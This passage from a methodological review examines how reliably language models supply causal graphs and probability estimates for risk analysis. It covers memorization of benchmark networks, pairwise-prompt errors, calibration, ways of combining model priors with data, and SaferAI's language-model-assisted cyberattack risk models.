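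Memorization probably explains part of the drop in performance from the Asia graph to the new graphs, but the new graphs may also be harder. GPT-4-Turbo, which came out after the new graphs and could have been trained on them, scored about the same as the earlier models, though all these models are now old.

Asia also stood out in two newer checks. Tench and Demeester gave gpt-5-nano the names of five networks and asked for their arrows. Its answer for Asia was almost perfect, but it reproduced only two of the 15 arrows in a network about football and none in the property network. It returned an empty list for Alarm, which is a refusal and not evidence either way. The other check tested 12 open models on six graphs and flagged five of the 72 model-graph combinations as possible memorization, all involving a version of Asia.

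High scores on Asia therefore provide almost no evidence of how well a model would do on new graphs. Failure to recite the other networks is weaker evidence that scores on those networks are informative about new graphs, because a model that can't recite a graph might still recognize its individual arrows.

### How often the training text mentions a link

A model can also answer correctly about individual causal links without having memorized any graph. Feng and colleagues tested OLMo and BLOOM, two small models whose training text is public. They counted how often the text contained phrases such as "smoking causes lung cancer" (13,652 times in OLMo's) and compared the counts with the models' answers. Accuracy was higher for links that appeared more often in the text.

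Causal links that are common in text might also be easier to identify, so the researchers tested the effect of frequency in an experiment. They invented 100 causal links between nonsense words such as "blaonge" and "goloneke", inserted them into documents up to 1,000 times each, and trained OLMo on the result. Accuracy rose with the number of insertions. Adding reversed or negated versions made the model less confident in the original links. Such statements also occur in OLMo's real training text, where "lung cancer causes smoking" appeared 99 times.

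The description of the setting also mattered. In one set of links that counted as correct, GPT-4o confirmed 69% without context, 92% when the context favoured the link and 27% when the context weakened it. Such shifts are often reasonable because a causal link can depend on the setting. For example, rain causes floods only where drainage is poor. But the background paragraph in an analyst's prompt can therefore add or remove arrows in the graph.

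These models were small, and the strongest current models may generalize better from related facts. But training text rarely covers causal links that involve a new AI system.

### Twelve models on six graphs

Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test so far in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*. They asked 12 open models, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, about every ordered pair of variables in six graphs. They used five different prompts, which brought the total to about 2.5 million questions. They used only six of the benchmark's 35 graphs because asking pair by pair takes so many questions. None of the models was a frontier model.

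The table shows averages for the five larger models. The last column gives the number of errors for an empty graph, which has no arrows and so has one error for each arrow in the reference graph.

| Graph | Variables | Arrows | Precision | Recall | Errors per 100 pairs | Errors per 100 pairs, empty graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia, modified | 7 | 8 | 61% | 83% | 14 | 19 |
| River quality | 15 | 25 | 22% | 60% | 29 | 12 |
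| COVID-19 vaccine | 20 | 26 | 41% | 55% | 10 | 7 |
| Coal gasifier | 39 | 39 | 7% | 51% | 23 | 3 |
| Liver disease | 70 | 123 | 9% | 59% | 19 | 3 |
| Nerve and muscle tests | 186 | 273 | 2% | 48% | 27 | 1 |

By Hamming distance, the models did worse than an empty graph on every graph except Asia, the one graph that some of them had probably memorized. They did have some knowledge, since 41% of their arrows on the COVID-19 graph were correct, compared with the 7% expected from random guesses. This graph is almost the same size as the 20-variable example, and the models' specificity on it was roughly 92%, so their low precision is mostly due to the base-rate problem.

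The five prompts gave the model the variables' names, their definitions, a request for step-by-step reasoning, five worked examples, or both examples and a request for reasoning. No prompt was consistently best. Reasoning and examples mostly made models answer "yes" more often. With definitions alone, Llama-3.3-70B found 16% of the arrows, and 30% of the arrows it reported were correct. When it also had to reason step by step, it found 84% of the arrows, but the share of reported arrows that were correct fell to 20%, and errors rose from about 7 to 32 per 100 pairs. The worked examples may have encouraged "yes" answers, because three of the five had the answer "yes", while at most one pair in five had an arrow in each of the six graphs.

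Larger models did better on five of the six graphs and no better on the sixth, which was the largest. Most of the improvement was on the Asia and COVID-19 graphs. Whether frontier models would do much better is an open question.

### Why an indirect link looks direct

Kumar and colleagues found that the models wrongly reported an arrow for 40% of pairs that the reference graph links only through other variables, 36% of pairs whose arrow runs the other way, and 28% of the remaining pairs without an arrow.

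Whether a link is direct depends on which other variables are in the graph. In the ransomware model, an arrow from capability to payment would be wrong because capability affects payment only through encryption, but the same arrow would be right in a graph containing only those two variables. The pairwise prompts described the domain and the two variables but did not list the others, so the model lacked the information needed to judge whether a link was direct. Breadth-first prompts make the model choose from the full list of variables, which may be why they had higher precision on the new graphs.

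Ordinary language adds to the confusion between direct and indirect causes. People write that smoking causes cancer without listing the steps in between, and most of the text that language models learn from has this form. Models make a similar mistake with regression coefficients when they overlook the other features in the regression.

The wording of the prompts probably also contributed. The question was "does A cause B?", and the word "directly" appeared only in the request for a confidence level. The two prompts that called for reasoning left it out of their instructions. But wording can't be the whole explanation, because the errors persisted in a follow-up test where four models chose between an arrow from A to B, an arrow from B to A, and no direct arrow. On the largest graph, they still drew an arrow for 13% to 91% of the pairs that had none.

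In the follow-up, the order in which the prompt listed the two variables also affected the answers. On that graph, Llama-3.3-70B found 99% of the arrows that ran from the first variable to the second and none of those that ran the other way. Tench and Demeester guard against this by asking in both orders and using the answer only if it stays the same.

However, indirect links account for only a small part of the false arrows. They have a higher error rate, but there are far fewer of them. About 89% of the false arrows in the main test joined pairs from the third group, in which the first variable has no effect on the second in the reference graph, even through other variables. Asking more clearly whether an effect is direct would leave most of these in place.

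### How much confidence to place in an arrow

An analyst could tolerate many false arrows if the model marked them as doubtful. Kumar and colleagues tested four measures of confidence: the confidence score the model gave, the probability it assigned to the words "yes" and "no", the share of the five prompts that produced the same answer, and the share of models that produced the same answer.

Stated confidence was a poor guide to whether an answer was correct. About 80% of the false arrows had a stated confidence of at least 80%. For the larger models, a correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one only 45% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

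Part of that second result looks like an artefact. The prompt asked for confidence that A directly causes B, but the scoring treated the number as confidence in whichever answer the model gave. A model that replied "No, 0%", meaning that A certainly does not directly cause B, was therefore scored as having no confidence in its answer. Llama-3.3-70B seems to have done this on the coal gasifier graph. Given only the names, it was right about 97% of pairs, yet its stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.967, which is possible only if nearly all the numbers were close to zero. With the worked examples, which included "No, 90%", the score improved to 0.173. Even with those examples, most models were more confident when they were wrong. The ambiguity doesn't affect the false arrows, because those were all "yes" answers.

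The models often gave their answer, "yes" or "no", a probability close to 1 whether or not it was correct. Agreement across prompts was a better guide to correctness. For the larger models, a correct answer had a 77% chance of having more agreement than a wrong one. Keeping only the arrows that at least four of the five prompts supported would remove 45% of the arrows and raise precision from 25% to 33%. This filter is useful for deciding which arrows to check first, although two in three of those it keeps would still be wrong.

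Agreement isn't a calibrated probability either. Its average Brier score for the larger models was 0.127, compared with 0.320 for stated confidence. Giving every pair in a graph the same probability, based only on the graph's number of arrows, would have scored better, at about 0.064. The differences between the four measures were not statistically significant, but with six graphs and a correction for six comparisons, no result could have reached significance.

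### What a match with an expert's graph proves

Experts drew most of these reference graphs, so a high score shows that a model's graph matches what those experts published, not that the arrows are causal. Tench and Demeester left out one forensic network because many of its arrows run from evidence to cause, including one from violence to age. The property network has no causal link between the growth of a property's expenses and the expenses themselves, so a model loses points for reporting one, even though that answer is sensible.

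Experts also choose how much detail to include in a reference graph, and another group might have added a step or merged two variables. Kumar and colleagues therefore do not claim that every arrow counted as false in their study is causally wrong. Such choices could explain some of the errors on a small graph, but they can hardly explain those on the largest, where the bigger models made about 9,000 errors on average against a reference graph of 273 arrows.

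A reference graph also depends on the rule for combining the experts' graphs. Five experts each drew a graph for the Alzheimer's study, and the published version keeps every arrow that at least two of them included. An arrow that three of the five left out can therefore count as correct. Suppose there are 90 possible arrows that shouldn't exist, and each expert independently draws 10% of them. The two-expert rule would put about seven of these in the reference graph, while a majority rule would put in about one.

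Srivastava and colleagues describe the disagreement among the five experts as substantial but give no figure for it. Kumar and colleagues had no estimates of agreement between experts for any of their six graphs. In the study by Feng and colleagues, 13 people judged single causal links in different contexts, which is much easier than drawing a whole graph. Their agreement with GPT-4o was 0.76, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

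The F1 of 0.56 on the Alzheimer's graph is hard to judge without a human score for comparison. It would be poor if a typical expert scored 0.9 but good if one scored 0.5. Researchers could estimate expert performance by scoring each expert's graph against a consensus of the other four.

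## How graph errors affect conclusions, and whether data can correct them

How much harm a graph error does depends on where it is in the graph. Some extra arrows have no effect on an estimate, but one missing common cause can make it wrong by a factor of three, even if every probability in the model is right.

### Correct probabilities with a wrong joint probability

Suppose an attack has three steps, each of which would succeed half the time if tried on its own. If the steps are independent, the probability of completing all three is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. Now suppose that a hidden variable, the attacker's capability, affects every step. Half of the attackers succeed at each step with probability 0.9, and the other half with probability 0.1. Each step still succeeds half the time overall, but the probability of completing all three is

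0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.365.

No check on the individual probabilities would reveal the mistake. The graph that omits capability also overstates the value of defences. Adding a fourth step of the same kind halves the estimate that assumes independence, to 0.063, but lowers the true probability by only 10%, to 0.328.

Records that follow the same attempts from step to step would reveal the error, because 82% of the attempts that pass the first step would also pass the second, compared with 50% under independence. An analyst who can't measure capability can still draw an arrow from each step to the next and use these conditional probabilities. The estimated probability of passing all three steps is then 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.82 = 0.336.

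### Three errors that change the predicted effect of an intervention

An intervention sets a variable from outside, for example by requiring every company to install some software. A graph can fit past records well and still predict the result of an intervention badly. The numbers in the next three examples are invented.

The first error is a reversed arrow. Suppose 20% of companies suffer an intrusion, and 60% of those then buy monitoring software, compared with 10% of the rest. In the records, 60% of companies with the software have had an intrusion, compared with 10% of those without it. A model with an arrow from software to intrusion can reproduce these records exactly. But it predicts that giving every company the software would raise the intrusion rate from 20% to 60%, when the rate would stay at 20%.

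A missing common cause can make a useless measure look effective. Suppose half of companies have well-funded security teams. Of these, 80% test their backups and 10% pay the ransom after their data is encrypted. Of the other companies, 20% test their backups and 40% pay. Within each group, testing makes no difference to payment. Overall, 16% of companies with tested backups pay, compared with 34% of those without. A model that leaves out funding would wrongly predict that compulsory testing would cut the payment rate from 25% to 16%. An analyst whose graph includes funding would compare companies with equal funding and find no difference. *Selecting valid adjustment sets with uncertain causal graphs* (2025) warns that a wrong graph can lead analysts to hold the wrong variables fixed without realizing it.

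A mediator is a variable through which one variable affects another. Suppose high-capability attackers make 20% of intrusion attempts. They use a certain hacking tool in 90% of their attempts, and low-capability attackers use it in 10% of theirs, but the tool doesn't help either group get in. As in the ransomware model, intrusion succeeds in 10% of attempts by the first group and 2% by the second. A model that wrongly treats the tool as a mediator between capability and intrusion, with no direct arrow from capability to intrusion, predicts that removing the tool would cut successful intrusions from 3.6% to 2.2% of attempts, when removing it would have no effect. If the share of high-capability attackers rises to 40%, the model predicts that 4.5% of attempts will succeed. The true figure is 5.2%, so the model misses almost half of the increase.

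Some wrong arrows affect conclusions much more than others, so *Causal Modeling of Adverse Pregnancy Outcomes via Adaptive LLM Proposals* (2026) evaluates graphs mainly by structural intervention distance rather than by the number of errors. *Graph Distance Based on Cause-Effect Estimands with Latents* (2025) proposes a similar measure for graphs with unobserved common causes.

### Graphs that data cannot tell apart

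We can test a graph by checking whether the independences it implies hold in the data. The graph with the wrong mediator implies that attackers' capability and intrusion are unrelated among attempts that use the tool. Records of attackers' capability would refute that. The graph with the reversed arrow can't be tested this way, because both directions allow any relationship between the two variables.

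Graphs that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent. According to *On the number and size of Markov equivalence classes* (2022), equivalent graphs have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same v-structures. A v-structure is two arrows that point to the same variable from two variables that aren't linked to each other. The graphs A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C are equivalent because in each, A and C are independent once B is known. In the v-structure A → B ← C, A and C are independent only while B is unknown.

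The ransomware graph has no v-structure, because capability and intrusion, which both have arrows into encryption, are themselves linked. Seven other graphs imply the same conditional independences, and each of the four arrows is reversed in at least one of them. Even unlimited records of the four variables would therefore not settle the direction of any arrow. The order of events settles the directions here, since nobody pays a ransom before the encryption. Order helps less with variables such as security spending and backup habits, which change together over years.

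*Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* (2025) reports that small graphs have, on average, fewer than three other graphs equivalent to them. But a graph of ten variables, all linked to each other, belongs to a class of 3.6 million equivalent graphs. If hidden common causes are allowed, even the average class grows exponentially with the number of variables. Some algorithms still choose a direction by making assumptions about the noise in the data, so their answers are only as reliable as those assumptions. A randomized experiment could determine the direction, for example by giving monitoring software to companies chosen at random.

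### Soft priors, hard constraints and disputed arrows

A soft prior makes graphs less probable the more they differ from the elicited one. In *A Causal Energy Prior for Learning Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026), the penalty on the true graph depends on its distance *E* from the elicited graph and a strength β. The true graph has a higher posterior probability than the elicited one only if the Bayes factor in its favour exceeds exp(β*E*). This means the data must be more than exp(β*E*) times as probable under the true graph as under the elicited one, or about 20 times when β*E* = 3. This threshold stays the same as cases accumulate, so enough data will normally correct a wrong graph.

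However, data cannot correct a wrong graph that is equivalent to the right one. Standard scores are the same for equivalent graphs, so the Bayes factor between them is 1 however much data the analyst collects. If the language model's answer puts 90% on one direction and 10% on the other, and the two graphs are equivalent, the posterior for the first direction is still 90% after a million cases.

Other soft priors work differently but have the same limit. In *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (2026), a language model generates imaginary cases, and the analyst decides how many real cases they should count as. *KG-SoftMAP* (2026) gives arrows from a knowledge graph a finite weight, so data can revise them.

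Srivastava and colleagues used a stricter, hard constraint with PC, a standard algorithm that starts with every pair of variables linked and deletes a link when the two are independent in the data, possibly after holding other variables fixed. They stopped PC from deleting any link in the language model's output, so the data could add links missing from that output but could not remove false ones.

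*Causal Ensemble Agent* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model much less influence. The model only sets how much each of several statistical algorithms counts when their combined support for a link is close to the cut-off, and it can't add an arrow that none of the algorithms found.

In *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution*, Batool, Qiu and colleagues (2026) keep every arrow that both the data and the language model support. They score each disputed arrow on how much it improves the fit (40% of the weight), whether it explains remaining nonlinear dependence (25%), and the language model's judgement (35%). They keep a disputed arrow if its score is positive, unless it would create a loop.

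### Averaging the two sources

In the broadest test, *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*, Kitson and Constantinou (2026) used 26 published networks with 8 to 70 variables. They ran three statistical algorithms on simulated samples of 10,000 cases and collected 18 replies per network from three small language models. For every pair of variables, the algorithms and the language models each assigned probabilities, summing to one, to an arrow in each direction, a link of unknown direction, and no link. They averaged the two sets of probabilities with equal weight. They then built the final graph by adding links with a combined probability of at least 0.3, strongest first, and skipping any that would close a loop.

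Suppose the data assign a probability of 0.6 to a link of unknown direction, 0.1 to each arrow and 0.2 to no link, while the language models assign 0.8 to the forward arrow and 0.2 to no link. Averaging them gives 0.45 for the forward arrow, 0.05 for the backward arrow, 0.30 for a link of unknown direction and 0.20 for no link. The final graph gets a forward arrow, and its direction comes entirely from the language models.

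| Average over 26 networks | Data alone | Language models alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Share of reference links found | 80% | 60% | 82% |
| Structural Hamming distance | 24.7 | 43.4 | 22.3 |
| The same distance between equivalence classes | 26.6 | 46.5 | 26.2 |

The combination had a higher F1 than the better of its two sources on 22 networks, with an average gain of 0.056. The data were better for finding links, but the language models gave the right direction for 96% of the links they found, compared with 77% for the data.

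The last row ignores directions that data can't settle, and the combination's advantage over data alone almost disappears there. The combination beat the better source on only 11 of the 26 networks. Kitson and Constantinou write that the benefit remains evident when these directions are ignored, but it is hard to see in these figures. Nearly all the improvement therefore comes from judgements that the data could not check. We know those judgements were right only from the reference graphs, which an analyst with a new problem would not have. Even at 96% accuracy, a graph with 20 such links would have at least one reversed arrow 56% of the time, if the errors were independent.

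### Dropping the weakest evidence

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (Li and Russo, 2026) addresses the problem that statistical tests on limited data often contradict each other. In the paper's example, education and race both influence occupation. The tests indicate that education and race are independent overall, which is correct, and also independent among people with the same occupation, which is wrong. No graph fits both of these findings and the other test results. The paper's program treats every finding as an argument with a certain strength and drops the weakest until the rest fit some graph.

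Li and Russo give the language model only the names and descriptions of the variables, and it lists arrows that must exist and arrows that can't. They ask five times and use only the arrows that appear in all five lists. A required arrow can set the direction of a link that the data support, but can't create a new link.

They tested the method on 54 new graphs. A program generated each graph's shape at random and filled it with concepts from CauseNet, a database of causal claims extracted from web pages. They then simulated 5,000 cases from each graph. The table shows average F1 scores.

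| Variables | Language model alone | Data alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| 15 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The gain over data alone shrinks from 0.14 to 0.02 as the graphs grow. With 15 variables, a version of PC that treated the same arrows as hard constraints did slightly better, at 0.67, so the argumentation itself may not add much on larger graphs.

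These scores are probably optimistic, because another language model wrote the descriptions after being given an account of the true graph. Many of the individual claims in CauseNet may also be in the language models' training data. Any false claim in CauseNet would count as correct.

### Do the gains hold on unfamiliar graphs?

Adding a language model to data can reduce errors in a causal graph, but the gains tend to be smaller on larger graphs. *CauScientist* (2026) reports that adding a language model cut the errors on the Cancer graph from 16 to 1.2, but language models can recite that graph perfectly. On the much larger Alarm graph, the best combination of language model and data had 17.8 errors, compared with 19.4 for data alone.

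Srivastava and colleagues' combination also did well on three of their four new graphs. The table shows F1 scores for one version of PC.

| New graph | Language model alone | Data alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, respiratory | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Bus delays in Sweden | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| COVID-19, complications (63 variables) | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

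Kitson and Constantinou disguised the names of their variables, but the model that wrote the new names had access to the reference graphs. Another model rated how easy each disguised network was to identify, and it still identified Alarm and several other classic networks. The average gain was 0.047 on the 12 networks it rated hardest to identify from the names alone and 0.064 on the other 14, so memorization is unlikely to explain most of the benefit. *DMCD* (2026), which tests another combined method, also found no sign that memorized graphs explained its results.

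A more serious limitation is that many of these tests simulate their data from the reference graph, without measurement errors or hidden common causes. Kitson and Constantinou expect the statistical algorithms to do worse on real data.

### When the language model is wrong

Data often fail to correct a language model's wrong answer. In Li and Russo's experiments, when the model's arrows were poor and the evidence from the data was good, adding the arrows lowered F1 by 0.122 on average. Their program treats the model's arrows as facts, so it drops test results from the data that conflict with them. When the model was given only variable names, without descriptions, the worst average loss was 0.013. F1 fell very little on well-known benchmark graphs, so testing on a benchmark that the model has memorized can hide this failure.

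Batool and colleagues combined a language model with data and got the best F1 on four of five small graphs. On the fifth, about walking patterns, the combination scored 0.683, below the 0.786 from data alone. The language model alone scored at most 0.257.

False constraints do similar damage in other methods. *Robust Causal Discovery under Imperfect Structural Constraints* (2025) found that one method's errors rose sharply as the number of false constraints grew. Srivastava and colleagues forbade random samples of the links that the language model had not reported, which lowered F1 on both graphs they tried. They also used statistical tests to choose arrows to delete from the combined graph, and this generally made it worse. But by their description, they first deleted the arrows with the lowest p-values, which are the ones the data support most. On the respiratory graph, deleting half of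 the arrows lowered precision from 64% to 42%, whereas deleting them at random would have left it about the same. Their results therefore don't show that data are useless for removing false arrows.

Tench and Demeester measured how accurate the added judgements must be to help. They combined eight statistical algorithms and consulted a simulated expert mainly where the algorithms disagreed. The expert improved F1 only if more than about half of its answers were right, and above that level the benefit grew steadily with its accuracy. Consulting the expert on every link was worse than consulting it on disputed ones, because it had more chances to reject correct links.

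*CausalGuard* (2026) uses data to prune and reweight graphs that a language model proposes, and its estimates remain stable under a wrong prior when the data are informative. No data exist on the effects of an unreleased AI system, so the Bayes factor between any two graphs is 1, whether or not they are equivalent. Data from past incidents can still test the parts of the ransomware graph that a release would leave unchanged, such as the link between encryption and payment. They can test the arrow from capability to encryption only if investigators recorded how capable the attackers were.

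## Reports from risk models and decision tools that already use these estimates

In December 2025, the research organisation SaferAI published nine risk models of AI-enabled cyberattacks in which a language model supplied most of the uplift estimates. The models demonstrate how such estimates carry through a full risk calculation, but the researchers advise against using the numbers for decisions.

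### Nine attack scenarios

Murray and colleagues listed types of attacker, target and attack method, which can be combined in 560 ways. They kept the nine combinations in the table, favouring those that are realistic, common in the past and likely to change with AI. Attackers' skill runs from level 1 (amateurs) to level 5 (the top operations of the most capable states), and the last column compares expected yearly losses with and without the best AI of October 2025.

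| Scenario | Attackers' level | Source of uplift estimates | Expected loss with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 1 | Language model | Rises most |
| Data theft using bought passwords | 2 | Language model | Rises |
| Stealing logins to sell | 2 | Language model | Rises |
| Denial of service | 3 | Language model | Rises |
| Ransomware, small companies | 3 | Nine human experts | Rises |
| Ransomware, large companies | 3 | Language model | Falls |
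| Sabotage of small infrastructure | 4 | Language model | Rises |
| Sabotage of large infrastructure | 4 | Language model | Rises |
| Espionage | 5 | Language model | Falls |

Each model calculates the expected loss by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the probability of success, and the damage. To estimate the probability of success, the researchers split the attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 objectives attackers pursue, such as getting into a network or spreading through it. Estimators gave the probability of each step assuming the previous one had succeeded. The model multiplies these probabilities because an attack succeeds only if every step does.

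The product is correct if estimators assume that an attacker who has passed one step has also passed all the earlier ones. If they consider only the previous step, the product can be too low, as in the three-step attack with a hidden capability variable. In that example, 89% of the attempts that pass the first two steps also pass the third, and using 89% instead of 82% gives the true probability.

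The researchers drew the structure themselves, with advice from cybersecurity experts, so these models don't test graphs elicited from language models. The structure still omits some plausible arrows. For example, more criminals would probably attempt an attack that succeeds more often, but the models don't link the number of attackers to the success rate. They also assume that defences stay the same as AI improves.

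### Where the numbers came from

The researchers used incident data and case studies for the baseline without AI, and one expert reviewed each scenario. They tested this kind of review by giving one reviewer 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasons. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a reviewer who misses a third of such errors would catch all three 30% of the time.

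To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each gave 50 estimates and revised them after a discussion. According to SaferAI's follow-up post, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, this one scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. At that rate, all nine scenarios would have cost about $90,000 and taken far more of the experts' time.

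Claude Sonnet 4.5 therefore supplied the remaining thousands of values, answering as five personas. The first prompt called for breaking a benchmark task into steps and describing what else an AI that could solve the task would be able to do. The second called for a range of plausible values, then checks for overconfidence, underconfidence and what the estimate would mean in practice, and then the final numbers. Each persona answered once, without seeing the others' answers.

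One cybersecurity expert then checked all the language model's uplift values for implausible ones. This is harder than reviewing a baseline, because nobody has seen criminals use an AI that can solve every task in both benchmarks. The expert could catch an absurd value, but an estimate that is too low by half may look reasonable. Murray and colleagues also worry that reviewers who receive a finished baseline model will anchor on its numbers, and the same could happen with uplift values.

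### Checks on the language model's estimates

Quarks and colleagues, also at SaferAI, ran four tests of the method, which Murray and colleagues summarise. In the first, the language model read descriptions of Cybench's hacking tasks and predicted how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. Its predictions correlated with the tasks' difficulty. This was the only test with known answers, but those answers were public and concerned how hard puzzles are, not whether crimes succeed.

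Two tests checked whether the estimates were coherent. For one step of an attack, the estimated uplift rose with the difficulty of the tasks the AI could solve. The estimates also changed in the right direction when the researchers made the attackers more skilled or the defenders better prepared. An estimator could pass both tests even if every number were wrong by a factor of three.

The fourth test compared the language model with the two human groups from Murray and colleagues' malware study. The language model's estimates were close to those of one group, apparently the more conservative one. In the replication by Lorenz and Fritz, GPT-5.1's estimates were closer to the other group's, so two language models that disagree could both pass this test.

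The researchers also checked whether the choice of benchmark affected the estimates. They compared the uplift implied by Cybench and BountyBench scores for AI systems with known scores on both. The two estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. This shows that the method is consistent, at least for those systems, but both estimates could share the same error.

The ransomware scenario for small companies was a harder test because the language model and the nine experts estimated all of it. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Errors of that size multiply, so if two quantities are each 70% lower, the expected loss is only 9% as large. In some places in the full risk model, the experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were more than ten times the language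 model's.

The estimates were also less coherent than those found earlier. The language model sometimes gave a lower uplift for an AI that could solve a harder task, even though the prompt specified that this AI could solve all the easier ones too. The task ranking may be part of the reason, since the one for BountyBench combined four rankings made by a language model, which an expert only partly checked.

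Some of the human estimates were also odd. One expert's value for attackers with AI was a third of the baseline without it, and another expert gave the same answer for all five capability levels. The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38, and the language model's personas were less consistent on average than the humans. This measures coherence with the group rather than calibration, because nobody knows the true values.

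### Two scenarios in which AI lowers the risk

When attackers use the AI of October 2025, the expected loss rises in seven of the nine scenarios and falls in the other two, large-company ransomware and espionage. The language model's stated reason for the fall was that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers and sometimes mislead them. Murray and colleagues identify the widths of the estimates as a second cause.

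For quantities with no upper limit, they used a PERT distribution, whose mean is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6, where *a* is the lowest possible value, *m* the most likely and *b* the highest. Suppose the most likely number of attackers without AI is 10, with a range of 5 to 100. The mean is (5 + 40 + 100)/6, or about 24. Now suppose the language model estimates that the most likely number with AI is 12, with a range of 9 to 15. The mean is then (9 + 48 + 15)/6 = 12. The expected number of attackers halves even though the most likely number rises by 20%.

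In the published models, the language model received baseline ranges that were often wide and skewed, but in some scenarios it returned much narrower and more symmetric ones. Comparing the two then mixes the effect of AI with differences in how the two sources express uncertainty. A reviewer who looks only for implausible best guesses would miss this error, since 12 attackers instead of 10 is a sensible estimate. One remedy would be to ask for the ratio between the two values directly, or to get both distributions from the same source.

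Ranges that are too narrow make the estimated uplift too low, even in scenarios where the total rises. Individual factors in the models for data theft, login theft and denial of service also fell below their baselines for this reason, but increases in other factors outweighed these decreases.

The human experts' distributions became more heavy-tailed as the AI's capability increased, as one would expect for systems nobody has seen yet. The language model's distributions showed no such pattern, and its uncertainty was lowest for the AI of October 2025. Rare, very large losses can make up much of an expected loss, so an estimator that leaves them out will understate the risk even if its medians are right.

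Each run of the researchers' simulation takes all its values from one estimator picked at random, so the result is a linear pool of the estimators' distributions for total risk. This method preserves disagreement among the estimators but can't add any, and five personas on one language model disagree much less than nine people do.

### Rankings and bottlenecks

Murray and colleagues consider the models useful for comparisons, such as deciding which defences to fund first, even though the exact numbers are unreliable. None of the four factors drives the increase in risk in every scenario, and the number of attempts per attacker is never the largest contributor. AI helps attackers most with getting into a network, running malicious code and doing the final damage, but this varies widely between scenarios.

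Comparisons are more reliable than totals only if the errors are similar on both sides. The error from narrow ranges differs between the sides because it is larger where the baseline was more skewed. In some scenarios, AI appears to make it harder for attackers to get into the network, and the researchers suspect that this error is the reason. A defender who relied on the ranking might move money away from a step that AI actually makes easier for attackers.

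The comparisons within the human-estimated scenario don't have this problem. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* reports that without AI, gaining administrator rights is a bigger obstacle for attackers than spreading through the network, but that the order reverses with the AI of late 2025. If that is right, defences against spreading matter relatively more than before. The finding is based on the judgement of nine people, and nobody has compared it with records of attacks.

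### Asking about steps or about the total

In a comment on the follow-up post, one reader questioned the whole approach. The reader argued that cybersecurity experts asked directly for the total yearly damage would allow for things that the models, which multiply narrow estimates, leave out. For example, profitable attacks attract more attackers, and heavy losses lead companies to improve their defences. The reader also argued that if experts agree on every step but not on the total, the structure chosen by the organisers is hiding the experts' disagreement.

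SaferAI's researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that a broad question leads each expert to imagine a different scenario. They cited studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which breaking a question into parts gave better estimates, but accepted that these may not apply to AI risk. They agreed that the fixed structure is probably the biggest weakness and would like to ask for totals as well, to see where the detailed model goes wrong.

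A language model could easily answer both kinds of question. A large gap between its direct estimate of the total and the product of its step estimates would reveal a problem without any outcome data. The espionage result is a good case for this test, because the language model would have to answer directly whether giving spies access to AI reduces the damage they do.

### From demonstration to use

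SaferAI has begun helping AI safety institutes and the European Commission develop their own risk models, and is extending the method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. There is demand for such models. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code of practice under the EU's AI Act calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it. But these partnerships don't show that anyone has based a decision on the models, and SaferAI had not yet compared its estimates with incident data when it announced the partnerships.

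One of the models makes a prediction that outsiders could check. Murray and colleagues expect that once AI can solve every task in BountyBench, each ransomware group will carry out substantially more attacks that combine encryption with data theft, enough for security companies to notice. Even if this happened, it would be hard to attribute the increase to AI, because AI capabilities and criminals' habits are changing at the same time.

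SaferAI defends publishing uncertain numbers by citing nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents in 1975 and partly rejected the findings in 1979. But the study had correctly identified seemingly minor events as a major source of risk, and the Three Mile Island accident began with such events that same year. The precedent supports publishing a risk model so that others can criticise it, but it is weaker support for using a language model to supply the estimates, since regulators later relied on far more human judgement. Lorenz and Fritz note that a later assessment of five US plants drew on several hundred experts over multiple years.

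Nuclear plants already use language models to search documents. Nuclear Engineering International describes software that answers workers' typed questions from the plant's own documents. It also reports that assistants from another project, NIVA, were tried across the industry for six months before their full release. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) criticises a more consequential use, in which generative AI speeds up the licensing of nuclear facilities. Neither searching documents nor drafting a licence application requires a language model to supply a probability. An engineer can't check an elicited failure probability against a source document, as a worker can with a retrieved answer.

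## Testing an elicited model before it is used

An analyst can't look up whether the language model's estimate of 0.4 for the share of high-capability attackers is right, but can test for mistakes that language models often make. The table lists nine checks in a workable order. They come from separate lines of research, and none of the studies behind them ran all nine.

| Check | Mistake it can detect | Counterpart for human experts | Status for language models |
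|---|---|---|---|
| Written definition of every quantity | Different readings of one question | SHELF and IDEA | Tested in one case |
| Unpublished seed questions from the same field | Biased guesses, narrow intervals | Classical Model | Tested, but not on uplift |
| Memorization and hidden-name checks | Recall instead of inference | None | Tested |
| Removal of evidence | Estimates that ignore the briefing | None, as people can't forget a briefing | Tested |
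| Rewording | Effects of anchors, order and format | Hard, as people remember the first wording | Tested |
| Repetition on other base models | One model's peculiarities | Several experts | Tested |
| Prior predictive checks | Priors that are plausible singly but not together | Feedback on what a curve implies | Proposed |
| Comparison of prior and data | Priors that outcomes contradict | The same test | Tested in regression |
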